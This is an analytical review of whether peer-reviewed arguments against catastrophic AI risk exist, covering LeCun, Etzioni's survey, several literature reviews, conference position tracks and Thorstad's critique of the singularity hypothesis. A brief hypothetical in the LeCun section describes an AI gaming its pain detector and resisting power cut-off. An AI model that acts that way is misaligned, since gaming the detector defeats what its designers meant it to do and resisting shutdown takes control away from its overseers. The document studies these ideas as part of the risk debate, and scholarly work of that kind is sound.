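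A search that finds no paper doesn't prove that none exists, and its strength as evidence depends on how thorough it was. Suppose that someone searches two indexes for everything LeCun has published since 2022, uses the terms "existential", "extinction", "takeover" and "superintelligence", reads the abstracts and finds nothing. Another person could repeat the search and add "guardrails" or "objective-driven AI", which is how LeCun tends to describe his approach to safety. The first search would have missed a paper that dismisses catastrophic risk in those words. It might also have missed a book chapter, or a paper that a conference has accepted but not yet published.

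### LeCun's position paper

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a 62-page position paper by LeCun, contains the technical argument behind the remark about hard-wired objectives. LeCun posted it in June 2022 on OpenReview, a website where conferences run their reviewing and authors can also invite public comments. It soon received about a dozen comments. Commenters can find mistakes as well as referees can, but LeCun did not have to satisfy them before the paper appeared.

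The paper describes an AI that uses a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, scores them with a "cost" module and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) explains that the cost has two parts. Designers hard-wire the "intrinsic cost", which stands for basic needs such as avoiding pain and hunger, and a trainable "critic" learns to predict the future intrinsic cost.

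LeCun's safety claim depends on the intrinsic cost. He says it must be immutable to keep the system from drifting towards bad behaviour, and that it could include something like empathy, which would make human pain unpleasant for the machine. The paper devotes only a few sentences to choosing such drives and gives no method for building them.

Referees would probably have asked for details of the design. To penalise human pain, the machine has to recognise it, and engineers might train a neural network to do so from labelled video. A system that searches for low-penalty outcomes could then find situations that the network misjudges. For example, it might learn that making films of happy people scores as well as helping anyone. If a low battery counts as hunger, the machine also has a reason to stop people from cutting off its power, which is a simple case of instrumental convergence.

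LeCun could reply that engineers would notice such faults in weak machines and fix them, and that people have selfish drives too and mostly cooperate. This is reasonable, but it would need evidence that a fix made in a weak machine still works in a much stronger one. In the *TIME* interview, LeCun himself calls safety a complicated engineering problem "that we haven't even begun to solve", because nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system. This is hard to reconcile with confidence that such a system would be safe by construction.

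The paper may never have gone through review. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), a preprint LeCun co-authored, still cites version 0.9.2 from 2022, which suggests that no journal version has replaced it. The preprint's reference list gives the source as "Open Review, 62(1):1–62", as though OpenReview were a journal with volumes and issues. A reader who checked only that list could easily take the paper for a journal article.

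Part of LeCun's proposal appeared in a journal in 2024, when the *Journal of Statistical Mechanics* published summer school lecture notes by Dawid and LeCun. The notes mostly explain energy-based models, which give low scores to combinations of data that fit together and high scores to those that don't. They describe the intrinsic cost briefly and have no section on safety, so even a careful review by the journal would not amount to approval of a claim that they do not defend.

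### Other items that look like reviewed dismissals

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, mention "doomers" in their opening paragraph, but they argue about terminology and do not make a case against catastrophic risk. They say that human intelligence is specialised, that AGI is therefore a confused goal, and that researchers should aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. They define this as AI that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and learn useful tasks that people cannot. If they are right, researchers should stop using the term AGI, but a machine that fits their definition could still be dangerous.

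They also say that much of the disagreement between the camps comes from terminology more than evidence. Koçak, Puranam and Truong's analysis of podcast arguments gives some reason to doubt this for existential risk, because they found that very few of the root disagreements were about definitions.

One technical claim in the preprint leads back to a talk. Goldfeder and colleagues say that errors in language models grow exponentially with the length of the answer, and they cite slides from a lecture that LeCun gave at Harvard in 2024. The slides give the formula

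P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

where e is the chance that any one word, or piece of a word, takes the answer off course, and n is the number of them. If e is 1%, an answer of 100 words stays on course about 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 words almost never does. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model cannot notice and correct them. A referee would want evidence for both assumptions, because LeCun's view that language models will not reach human-level intelligence draws on this argument. Even if a conference accepts the preprint, its reviewers will have assessed a case about AGI and specialisation, not one about catastrophic risk.

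*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), the interview in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, is easier to misread. LeCun talks to James Manyika, a senior Google executive, mainly about AI in science. He calls the idea that ten people working in secret could build AGI within a few years "complete BS", the same phrase he had used in the *Wall Street Journal* about the existential threat from AI. Someone who searched for the phrase and saw the name of an academic journal might wrongly conclude that he had dismissed the existential risk there.

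LeCun and Manyika do not discuss catastrophic risk in the interview. They come closest when LeCun says that even if AI systems become better than people at research, "we will still be their boss". Manyika then moves on to whether human direction would limit what science can achieve. A referee would have asked how people keep control over systems that outperform them, but an interviewer does not have to.

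LeCun also explains in the interview why he thinks researchers should publish. He has seen ideas rise through company hierarchies and look amazing because nobody challenged them, and he says peer review "can stop you from fooling yourself". This is a good argument for submitting his own case about AI risk to peer review.

In the headline of a June 2023 editorial, *Nature*'s editors told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. Like other editorials, it was not peer reviewed. It is mainly an argument about priorities, so even with peer review it would be a poor source for the claim that the risk is negligible.

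Mitchell's 2024 piece in *Science*, *Debates on the Nature of Artificial General Intelligence*, is an invited column about what people mean by AGI, so it is not a reviewed dismissal of catastrophic AI risk. Goldfeder and colleagues cite it for a definition given by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the hardest item to classify. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025, in a series of essays connected with a symposium on AI and democratic freedoms. The essay is long, carefully argued and full of references, but it did not go through a journal's review. Scholars have discussed it widely since, so it has had more expert criticism than many reviewed papers.

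Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. The last stage is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change how they work and regulators want evidence of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that risk depends on power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that a capable system has only as much power as people give it. In their view, people can limit that power through audits, monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes without first working out how to give AI the right goals.

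"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats catastrophe from misaligned AI as speculative but does not call it impossible, a more cautious position than a dismissal. It recommends policies that make society more resilient whichever view is right, and warns that restricting AI to a few companies could make society more fragile. It also makes testable predictions, such as that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

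Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on slow adoption. If companies quickly hand control of important systems to AI to save money, safeguards may not be in place when people need them. They reply that poorly controlled AI makes a bad product, so companies have commercial reasons to control it. A referee could have asked how well that incentive has worked in other industries, particularly where most of the harm falls on people who are not customers.

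### Oren Etzioni's survey

Unlike most critics, Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, collected data. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for a long record of significant contributions. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, it quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and had one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

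Eighty Fellows replied, a response rate of 41%.

| Answer | Share of replies | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016, under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". When AI Impacts consulted the article in 2019, the headline was the milder claim that most experts think AI isn't as much of a threat as readers might think. Both headlines describe experts' views on whether AI is a threat, but Etzioni had asked only for a date.

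That was the main complaint in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell had taken part in the survey and answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni described that period as beyond the foreseeable horizon and counted such answers as evidence that the experts saw no threat, but Russell believed there was one. He and Dafoe remark that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

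They add that the same data would have supported the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". The figures do add up to 75% (7.5% plus 67.5%), but "inevitable" is too strong for people who only said when they thought it would happen.

Dafoe and Russell prefer Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, which did ask about consequences. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad", with "extremely bad" meaning existential catastrophe. A referee would have been just as strict about this survey, because only 29 of the 100 replied and the combined figure does not show how much of the 15% was for catastrophe rather than ordinary harm.

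A referee reading Etzioni's article before publication would have seen that the question did not test the claim in the headline. The easiest solution would have been to add a second question asking how likely superintelligence was to cause a catastrophe if it arrived. The answer categories were also too coarse. "In more than 25 years" covers both someone who expects superintelligence in 26 years and someone who expects it in 500. Because Fellows could give only one answer, someone who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years and a 70% chance of a later date would presumably have chosen the later one, and the results would not have included the 30%.

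The 113 Fellows who did not reply could have changed the result. If none of them would have said "never", the true share for that answer among all 193 is about 10%. If all of them would have, it is about 69%. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but Etzioni would have needed some information about the 113 to show that the 80 who replied were typical.

Many journals would also have asked him to declare an interest. Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* reports that Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, formed the institute in 2014 partly to counter messages that AI could threaten humanity. Russell had publicly taken the opposing position. Both facts would help a reader understand why the two men drew such different conclusions from the percentages, though neither fact changes the percentages themselves.

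The exchange had no referees, but it had some features of scientific review. *MIT Technology Review* was a public venue for criticism, one of Longino's conditions, and it printed Etzioni's response on 2 November 2016. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, and said that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not address the objection that he had never asked his survey respondents about a threat, and said of the remaining differences that "time will tell".

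The survey would still have been worth publishing with a more modest conclusion. In 2016, nearly all of the 80 Fellows who replied thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. That is useful evidence about what experts expected at the time, but not about whether they thought superintelligence would be dangerous.

Etzioni later made his view easier to check. In a 2020 article for the same magazine, he listed developments that would warn people that human-level AI was approaching, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and systems that can formulate their own learning problems. Reviewers could debate whether these are the right signs and whether they would come early enough for anyone to act on them.

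## Searching the reviewed literature for the case against catastrophic risk

LeCun and Ng may never have submitted their case against worrying about AI to a journal, but someone less famous could have published the same case. Searching for the claim instead of the person could turn up such a paper. The search terms and the rules for keeping a paper both affect how many papers are found, so it's best to set them before starting.

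### Planning the search

Scopus and Web of Science are the usual starting points. Both are subscription databases that index selected journals and conference proceedings, so most of their contents have passed some kind of review. They also index editorials and letters, which the searcher has to remove. Google Scholar covers much more, including preprints and student theses, but has no reliable filter for peer review. DBLP is useful for computer science conferences, and PhilPapers, an index of philosophy, is useful for work on superintelligence that computer scientists may never see.

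The search terms probably matter more than the database. A paper can weaken the case for catastrophe without mentioning catastrophe. For example, an economist might argue that self-improving software would soon run into diminishing returns, and discuss only the effect on growth. A search should therefore cover each step of the argument for catastrophic risk as well as its conclusion.

| What the paper disputes | Terms to combine with "artificial intelligence" |
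|---|---|
| That a catastrophe is likely | "existential risk", "catastrophic risk", "human extinction", "loss of control" |
| That superhuman AI is possible or near | "superintelligence", "artificial general intelligence", "limits of deep learning" |
| That AI would improve itself rapidly | "singularity", "intelligence explosion", "recursive self-improvement" |
| That it would have dangerous goals | "orthogonality thesis", "instrumental convergence", "power-seeking" |
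| That people would fail to stop it | "containment", "shutdown", "human oversight" |
| That the risk deserves attention now | "longtermism", "AI hype", "distraction" |

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. Papers for and against these claims use the same vocabulary, so sorting them by position requires reading the abstracts.

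*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) provides a useful checklist of 35 objections to worrying about AI, grouped into priorities, technical matters, AI safety work, ethics, bias and miscellaneous points. Most are reasons someone might give for thinking a catastrophe is unlikely, such as "Self-Improvement is Impossible" or "We can Always just Turn it Off", and few state that conclusion directly. A search for "existential risk" could therefore miss a paper on either of these objections.

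A reasonable rule for sorting the search results would keep journal articles and full conference papers that argue for a lower risk or against a step in the argument for catastrophe, and exclude papers that only mention the subject. Preprints, editorials and invited columns can go on a separate list. At least two people should read each paper and record what it claims, what period the claim covers, what evidence it gives, and who has replied. They should also record whether it argues that catastrophe is unlikely, disputes one step, or criticises the way people talk about the risk. Counting these together will overstate how many papers reject the risk.

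### Eighty-one papers on existential risk

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) did a search of this kind for *AI going rogue?*, a review in *AI and Ethics* of what papers on existential risk from AI take for granted. On 27 September 2024 they searched Web of Science, which returned 74 records, and Scopus, which returned 159. After removing 45 duplicates, they read the abstracts of the remaining 188 records, where there were any, and kept 110 papers for a full assessment. They then dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria, which left 81. At least two of the three authors read each paper in this final sample, using a shared coding sheet.

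Only "a small number" of these papers treat talk of losing control of AI as highly speculative or without value. Bareis and colleagues don't say how many, but they describe several critical papers:

- Johnson and Verdicchio complain that futurists can present misleading and contradictory scenarios because real understanding is missing.
- The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis.
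- Leggett compares an uncontrollable AI to corporate capitalism, which in his view already manipulates people better than any human could.
- Hyde attacks longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority.
- Singler examines stories about an AI apocalypse and how they affect people's ideas about themselves.

These five papers make very different criticisms. Hyde's objection concerns what people owe to distant generations, and someone could accept it and still expect AI to kill everyone in 2040. Leggett's paper has "the End of Humanity" in its title and offers little reassurance. Going by the review's descriptions, Thorstad's paper, which disputes one route to superintelligence, bears most directly on how likely a catastrophe is. The review does not describe any of the five as concluding that the risk is negligible.

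How a sixth paper is classified depends on the purpose of the coding. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in the journal *AI & Society* that language agents, which are AI systems built around language models, reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. Bareis and colleagues were studying how authors make claims about the future, so they discuss the paper as an example of speculative risk calculation. Someone coding it for its conclusion would list it among the arguments for lower risk. The team has posted the *Full list of literature corpus* (2025) online, so other researchers can re-sort the 81 papers for a different purpose.

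### How speculative the rest is

Bareis and colleagues harshly criticise most of the other papers. They find that authors move from discussing AI to discussing AGI without defining AGI, and that many treat machine consciousness as a matter of time, although philosophers still dispute whether it is possible. They also object to widespread calculations of when AGI will arrive or how likely disaster is, because numbers make a guess look precise. They say almost none of the papers discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, data centres and politics.

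The complaint about missing material limits is strong, because a forecast of rapid self-improvement should explain where the extra computing power would come from. The complaint about consciousness counts against papers that rely on AI being conscious. Many arguments for catastrophic risk do not rely on this, because an AI that competently pursues a harmful goal is dangerous whether or not it feels anything.

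Their objection to numbers is weaker. False precision is a real fault, but an author who puts a probability on each step gives critics something definite to dispute, unlike one who writes only that catastrophe is "possible" or "absurd". The review would also be easier to assess with more numbers, since it reports its findings as "many papers", "a considerable proportion" or "few".

It is also sometimes hard to tell which cited works are among the 81. The review's discussion of the literature on sudden breakthroughs cites a 2017 web article by Eliezer Yudkowsky and a 2013 book, *AI-Foom Debate*, by Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky. Both came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on dangers from advanced AI, and neither is a journal article. The review attributes to both men the view that advanced AI depends mainly on an unforeseen key idea. But in the book, Hanson argues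 against Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden leap by a single project.

The review, published in a peer-reviewed journal, itself comes close to being a dismissal. It concludes that futures in which AI poses an existential risk are better described as speculative "wishful worries" than as plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. Brock, who coined the phrase, meant problems that would be nice to have compared with the real agonies of the present.

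The review examines how 81 papers argue, so even if all its criticisms are correct, they show only that those papers argue badly, not that the danger is small. Bareis and colleagues say as much when they describe these futures as ones that nobody can prove or disprove, only judge as more or less plausible. That would justify asking for better evidence, but not being confident that the danger is large or small.

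Their result should also worry anyone who treats peer review as a guarantee of quality. They hypothesised that indexing in Scopus and Web of Science ensures rigorous scrutiny, including of the arguments, but they found bold claims and doomsday rhetoric in the indexed journals. If they are right, reviewers have been lax with people who predict catastrophe, and a sceptic could fairly ask why dismissals of the risk should be faulted for lacking review.

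### What the search terms left out

Bareis and colleagues list as a limitation that critical voices "seem to publish elsewhere", outside the two databases. Their search terms may partly explain this. The main part of the search required "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction" together with "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Other parts covered "uncontrollable AI" and "rogue AI". They then kept only papers that focused mainly on existential risk.

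People who take existential risk seriously are the most likely to write papers focused on it. Someone who thinks the idea is confused may write about the limits of machine learning and mention extinction once or not at all. Ragnar Fjelland published "Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized" in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* in 2020. If he is right, most scenarios involving AGI cannot happen. But the search would have found his article only if it contained one of the chosen phrases, and the team would have kept it only if they judged existential risk to be its main subject.

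The search also stopped in September 2024, sixteen months before the review came out, and covered only papers in English. It is hard to repeat from the printed search string, because the brackets don't match and the word "and" before the part about rogue AI is ambiguous. If the databases treated "and" as a search operator, every record had to mention rogue AI. More probably it just introduces another search, but someone repeating the work would have to ask the reviewers.

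The review's search was designed to find out what people who write about existential risk assume, and none of this makes it a bad search for that purpose. However, a reader who uses it to count reviewed papers *against* existential risk will get too low a number.

### Whether the opposing case is still scarce

Swoboda and colleagues, whose restatements of three popular arguments came up earlier, reached a similar view. In their January 2025 preprint, they say that critics of existential risk get plenty of attention in the media but much less in academic work. They find "hardly any scholarly publications" that develop the opposing position rigorously and systematically. They acknowledge some exceptions and name one, a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon that questions the usual argument from superintelligence to existential risk.

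This is an impression from people who know the field, since they don't describe a search. It also concerns only systematic cases against existential risk. Such a case would have to address several steps of the argument, so a good paper on one step would not qualify.

The statement looks a little too strong now. Thorstad's article appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, before the preprint. It deals with only one premise, but that premise supports many of the best-known scenarios. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper had been online since 2023. Since then, Hoes and Gilardi have tested one version of the distraction argument in an experiment, and Bareis and colleagues have published their review. Swoboda and colleagues have also discussed three popular objections in a journal article, although they reject all three.

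A search will find reviewed papers that dispute some part of the case for catastrophe, but very few that defend an outright dismissal. Bareis and colleagues come closest with their conclusion about priorities. Fjelland's claim is also confident, but it concerns general AI, which a catastrophe might not require. The scarcity that Swoboda and colleagues describe seems to persist for confident, reviewed arguments that the overall probability of catastrophe is negligible.

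### Where sceptics have published

A rough check is to take a long list of sceptical writing and see where each item appeared. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) surveys objections and has 139 numbered references, the latest from 2021. These include replies to sceptics and general background as well as sceptical pieces, so they need sorting first.

The totals below are this report's own count. An item counts as sceptical if its title, or the survey's description of it, shows that it argues human-level AI is impossible or far off, that it would not be dangerous, or that worry about it is misplaced. News stories that report someone else's argument also count. Items that deal only with jobs, argue both sides or have an unclear position do not. Venues are taken from the reference list, and an item with no named venue is listed under websites unless it is a research paper.

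| Where the sceptical item appeared | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers, magazines and online outlets | 31 | 46% |
| Blogs, forums, newsletters and other websites | 29 | 43% |
| Scholarly journals | 4 | 6% |
| Think tanks, consultancies and essay series | 3 | 4% |
| Research papers with no venue given | 1 | 1% |
| Total | 68 | 100% |

Someone else applying the rule might add or remove several items, mostly in the first two rows. The journal row is more reliable, because only 11 of the 139 references name a scholarly journal and each can be considered separately. The four sceptical references are Fjelland's article, the paper by Johnson and Verdicchio that Bareis and colleagues also found, an attack on "strong AI" by Braga and Logan in *Information*, and a response to Bostrom by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.

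Journals publish some pieces without review by outside specialists, so at most four items in that row were reviewed. Some publications with "journal" in their names also aren't academic journals. *Document Journal*, which published an article on Elon Musk's "existential paranoia", is a fashion and culture magazine.

Searching by claim also finds work that a search of one person's interviews could miss. LeCun wrote "Don't Fear the Terminator" with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador for *Scientific American* in 2019, four years before his remarks in Paris. Anyone restating his view should read this earlier written statement, though it is a magazine article and not the missing reviewed version. Brooks's essay on the seven deadly sins appears twice in the list, once from his own site and once from *MIT Technology Review*, and counts twice in the table.

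Of the 71 references that did not count as sceptical, seven (about 10%) name a scholarly journal, compared with 6% of the sceptical ones. Those 71 include replies to sceptics, but also background works such as Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy therefore cite few journal articles of any kind, and their choice of sources may explain much of the low figure for sceptics. They may have preferred popular pieces because those have more readers or are easier to answer.

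Their list ends in 2021, so it leaves out Müller and Cannon's paper. It also can't be treated as a random sample of sceptical writing. But the two people who compiled it set out to collect the objections, and they found nearly all of them in places where no outside specialist had to approve the argument.

People who warn about AI have long relied on the same sort of outlets. Bareis and colleagues cite a 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy, which found that blogs, books and commentaries dominated the debate over catastrophic AGI. The 81 papers suggest that more of those who warn have since moved into journals.

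### Scepticism and science denial

Both surveys side with those who warn of catastrophic risk. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy say in their abstract that they sort sceptical views "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that the views are mistaken. They do draw a useful distinction, close to that between dismissal and doubt. Denialists dismiss the idea that AI is dangerous, while sceptics accept some danger but doubt how large it is and want more research.

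In the 2021 survey, Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk". He compares it to denial of human-caused climate change and says that people should call it out as they do denial in history, healthcare and biology. He also likens the AI industry's conflict of interest to that of tobacco companies.

Sceptics would reject the comparison, with good reason. Climate scientists can point to temperature records, tested physical theory and decades of assessment by people from many disciplines. Yampolskiy's evidence for a consensus is mainly open letters, industry coalitions and the number of research centres working on safety. Elsewhere he describes it as the consensus "of the AI Safety community", whose members mostly joined because they were already worried. His list of objections includes "Majority of AI Researchers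 is not Worried". He also reports that a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control.

He answers that most AI researchers are experts in the wrong thing. Someone who knows all about cement, he says, may not know where to put emergency exits. He has a point, since researchers don't learn how a superintelligence would behave by designing a better image classifier. But safety researchers have never observed a superintelligence either, so their expertise is hard to test on the question that matters most.

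Yampolskiy himself reserves "pure denialism" for people who deny risks from existing systems. He thinks "skepticism" is the fairer word for doubts about future superintelligent systems, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test systems that do not exist. For the catastrophic scenarios discussed here, the comparison with climate denial is therefore much stronger than his own definitions justify. It may also discourage sceptics from submitting careful papers to people they expect to call them deniers.

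### Position tracks

Until recently, machine learning researchers had a practical reason not to submit arguments about catastrophic risk to their field's main conferences. These conferences are chiefly for original research and new results, and an essay on why AI will not take over contains neither. Philosophy and AI ethics journals were open to such essays, but few machine learning researchers build a career by publishing in them.

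In 2024, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) introduced a position track, which reviews papers that argue for an opinion instead of reporting new technical results. ICML tells reviewers to judge mainly whether a paper presents a compelling position that deserves more exposure in the field, even if they disagree with it. The track welcomes controversial topics but still expects evidence, reasoning, background and proper citation.

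The other large machine learning conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), followed in 2025 with almost the same criteria. NeurIPS (2025) promised to publish accepted position papers in the conference proceedings alongside the technical ones.

ICML (2024) reported 75 position papers in the first year of its position paper track, and more than 2,600 papers in the main track. The main track accepted 27.5% of submissions. ICML has said it expects a similar rate for position papers, but its 2024 fact sheet does not include the number submitted.

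NeurIPS was much stricter. It accepted 40 of 657 submissions, or about 6%, according to *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025). Engelhardt, Gorman and their colleagues rejected 140 submissions (21%) without full review. After withdrawals, 496 papers received a full review, and NeurIPS accepted about 8% of them.

These rules for position papers suit a dismissal of catastrophic risk, because a reviewer who fears AI is not supposed to reject a paper for calling that fear groundless. The author would still have to cite the strongest opposing work and support each step, which an interview does not require. Acceptance would mean less than it does for a technical result, because the reviewers would only have to find the position worth hearing, not correct. The same is true of a position paper that predicts catastrophe.

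The dates also affect what anyone can infer from a missing paper. When LeCun spoke in Paris in June 2023, neither conference had a position track, and his 2022 position paper had no obvious place at either. By the time he spoke to Axios in spring 2026, ICML had run its track twice and NeurIPS once. But the NeurIPS track accepted 8% of submissions, so it could easily have rejected a good paper, and the list of accepted papers would not show that the paper had been submitted.

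Some accepted papers address related questions. In 2024 ICML accepted "Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims", by Patrick Altmeyer and three colleagues. They argue that finding meaningful patterns inside a language model is not evidence that the model is close to AGI. This removes one bad reason for thinking AGI is near, but leaves open how dangerous AGI would be. dblp's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025) lists "AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work" among the papers chosen for a talk. Judging by its title, the paper is about priorities, and a person could accept its argument while thinking catastrophe quite likely.

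It is still unclear whether either conference has accepted a paper arguing that catastrophic risk is low. Titles are a poor guide, for the same reason that "existential risk" is a poor search term, so someone would have to read the abstracts. There are 75 from ICML in 2024 and 40 from NeurIPS in 2025, plus ICML's lists for 2025 and 2026. After complaints that the first year was biased against technical topics, NeurIPS said it wants more consistent acceptance rates across its tracks and a broader range of position papers. A technical argument for low risk may therefore have a better chance there than in 2025.

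## Reviewed arguments that superhuman AI is out of reach or will come slowly

The singularity hypothesis holds that self-improving AI would soon become far more intelligent than people. It goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

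In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect such growth. *Philosophical Studies* accepted the article in March 2024 and put it online that May, and Oxford University's repository lists it as peer reviewed. In a footnote, Thorstad thanks an anonymous referee for pressing him to discuss scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model's errors fall as developers add data and computing power. Tom Davidson, who later co-wrote a reply to the article, also commented on a draft.

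### How fast the growth would have to be

Thorstad attacks the version in which the general intelligence of AI systems grows at an accelerating rate until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and humanity's fate depends on them. For the sake of argument, he accepts that machines can have general intelligence, an idea that Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, considers incoherent. He also accepts that AI may come close to human ability. His article therefore doesn't support the claim that human-level AI is impossible.

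Growth that sounds fast may still be far too slow for an intelligence explosion. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most advocates of the explosion idea have in mind a faster kind of growth, called hyperbolic, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and intelligence approaches infinity at a definite date. In one model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence first doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

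The growth would also have to last. A well-known 1960 model of world population followed a hyperbolic curve and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad begins by calling the growth claim extraordinary, meaning that it is improbable before anyone looks at the specific evidence and so needs strong evidence to be credible. An advocate can dispute this low starting probability on the grounds that past research depended on humans, who could not be copied, and its record may therefore be a poor guide to research by software.

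His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. The productivity of computer chip research also fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry had to greatly increase its research to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law.

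The eighteen-fold fall is less damaging to the singularity hypothesis than it looks. Those 43 years contain about 21 doublings, so each one took roughly 14% more research effort than the one before. If the chips themselves did the research, each doubling of chip capacity could also double the research effort available. The effort needed would rise by only 14%, so the next doubling would take a little over half as long. If better chips added only 10% to the research effort, progress would slow down. Judging the hypothesis by diminishing returns therefore also requires an estimate of how much research effort better machines would add.

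Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. This is a good argument against AI becoming vastly superhuman overnight. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of AI progress into a year, leaving little time to test each new system.

Physical limits are a related obstacle. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them into the same space risks overheating. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. Growth must eventually reach such limits, but the argument doesn't establish whether that would happen before or after AI became dangerous.

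Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best circuits had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times, or 25 doublings. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible. If each doubling instead added a fixed amount of intelligence, computers would have gained 25 times that amount. He cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

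However, whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings rise by a fixed number of points each time a player's odds of winning multiply by a fixed factor, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad is right that advocates should say what they mean by a machine that is "a thousand times more intelligent", but his own claim that intelligence grows slowly needs the same clarification.

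### His answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that is true, each generation of AI can improve the next by at least the same percentage as it was itself improved. As evidence, he says that the difference in intelligence between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing helped invent the computer while the average person designed nothing comparable.

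Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over many rounds of improvement. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design computers, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing them. Chalmers could speak only of design ability instead, but then he needs Turing's machines to have had some, and it isn't obvious that they did.

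Bostrom's argument is more detailed. He puts it as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort each further improvement takes. If the system does its own research, optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. With constant recalcitrance, the rate of change of I is proportional to I, so growth is exponential. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. The rate is then proportional to I², because the system puts in more effort as I rises and each improvement takes less.

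Bostrom suggests several ways in which improvement might stay easy. Thorstad finds some of them, such as training AI on more text or running it on better hardware, plausible but too modest. He thinks others, such as a single brilliant programming insight, restate the hope without adding evidence.

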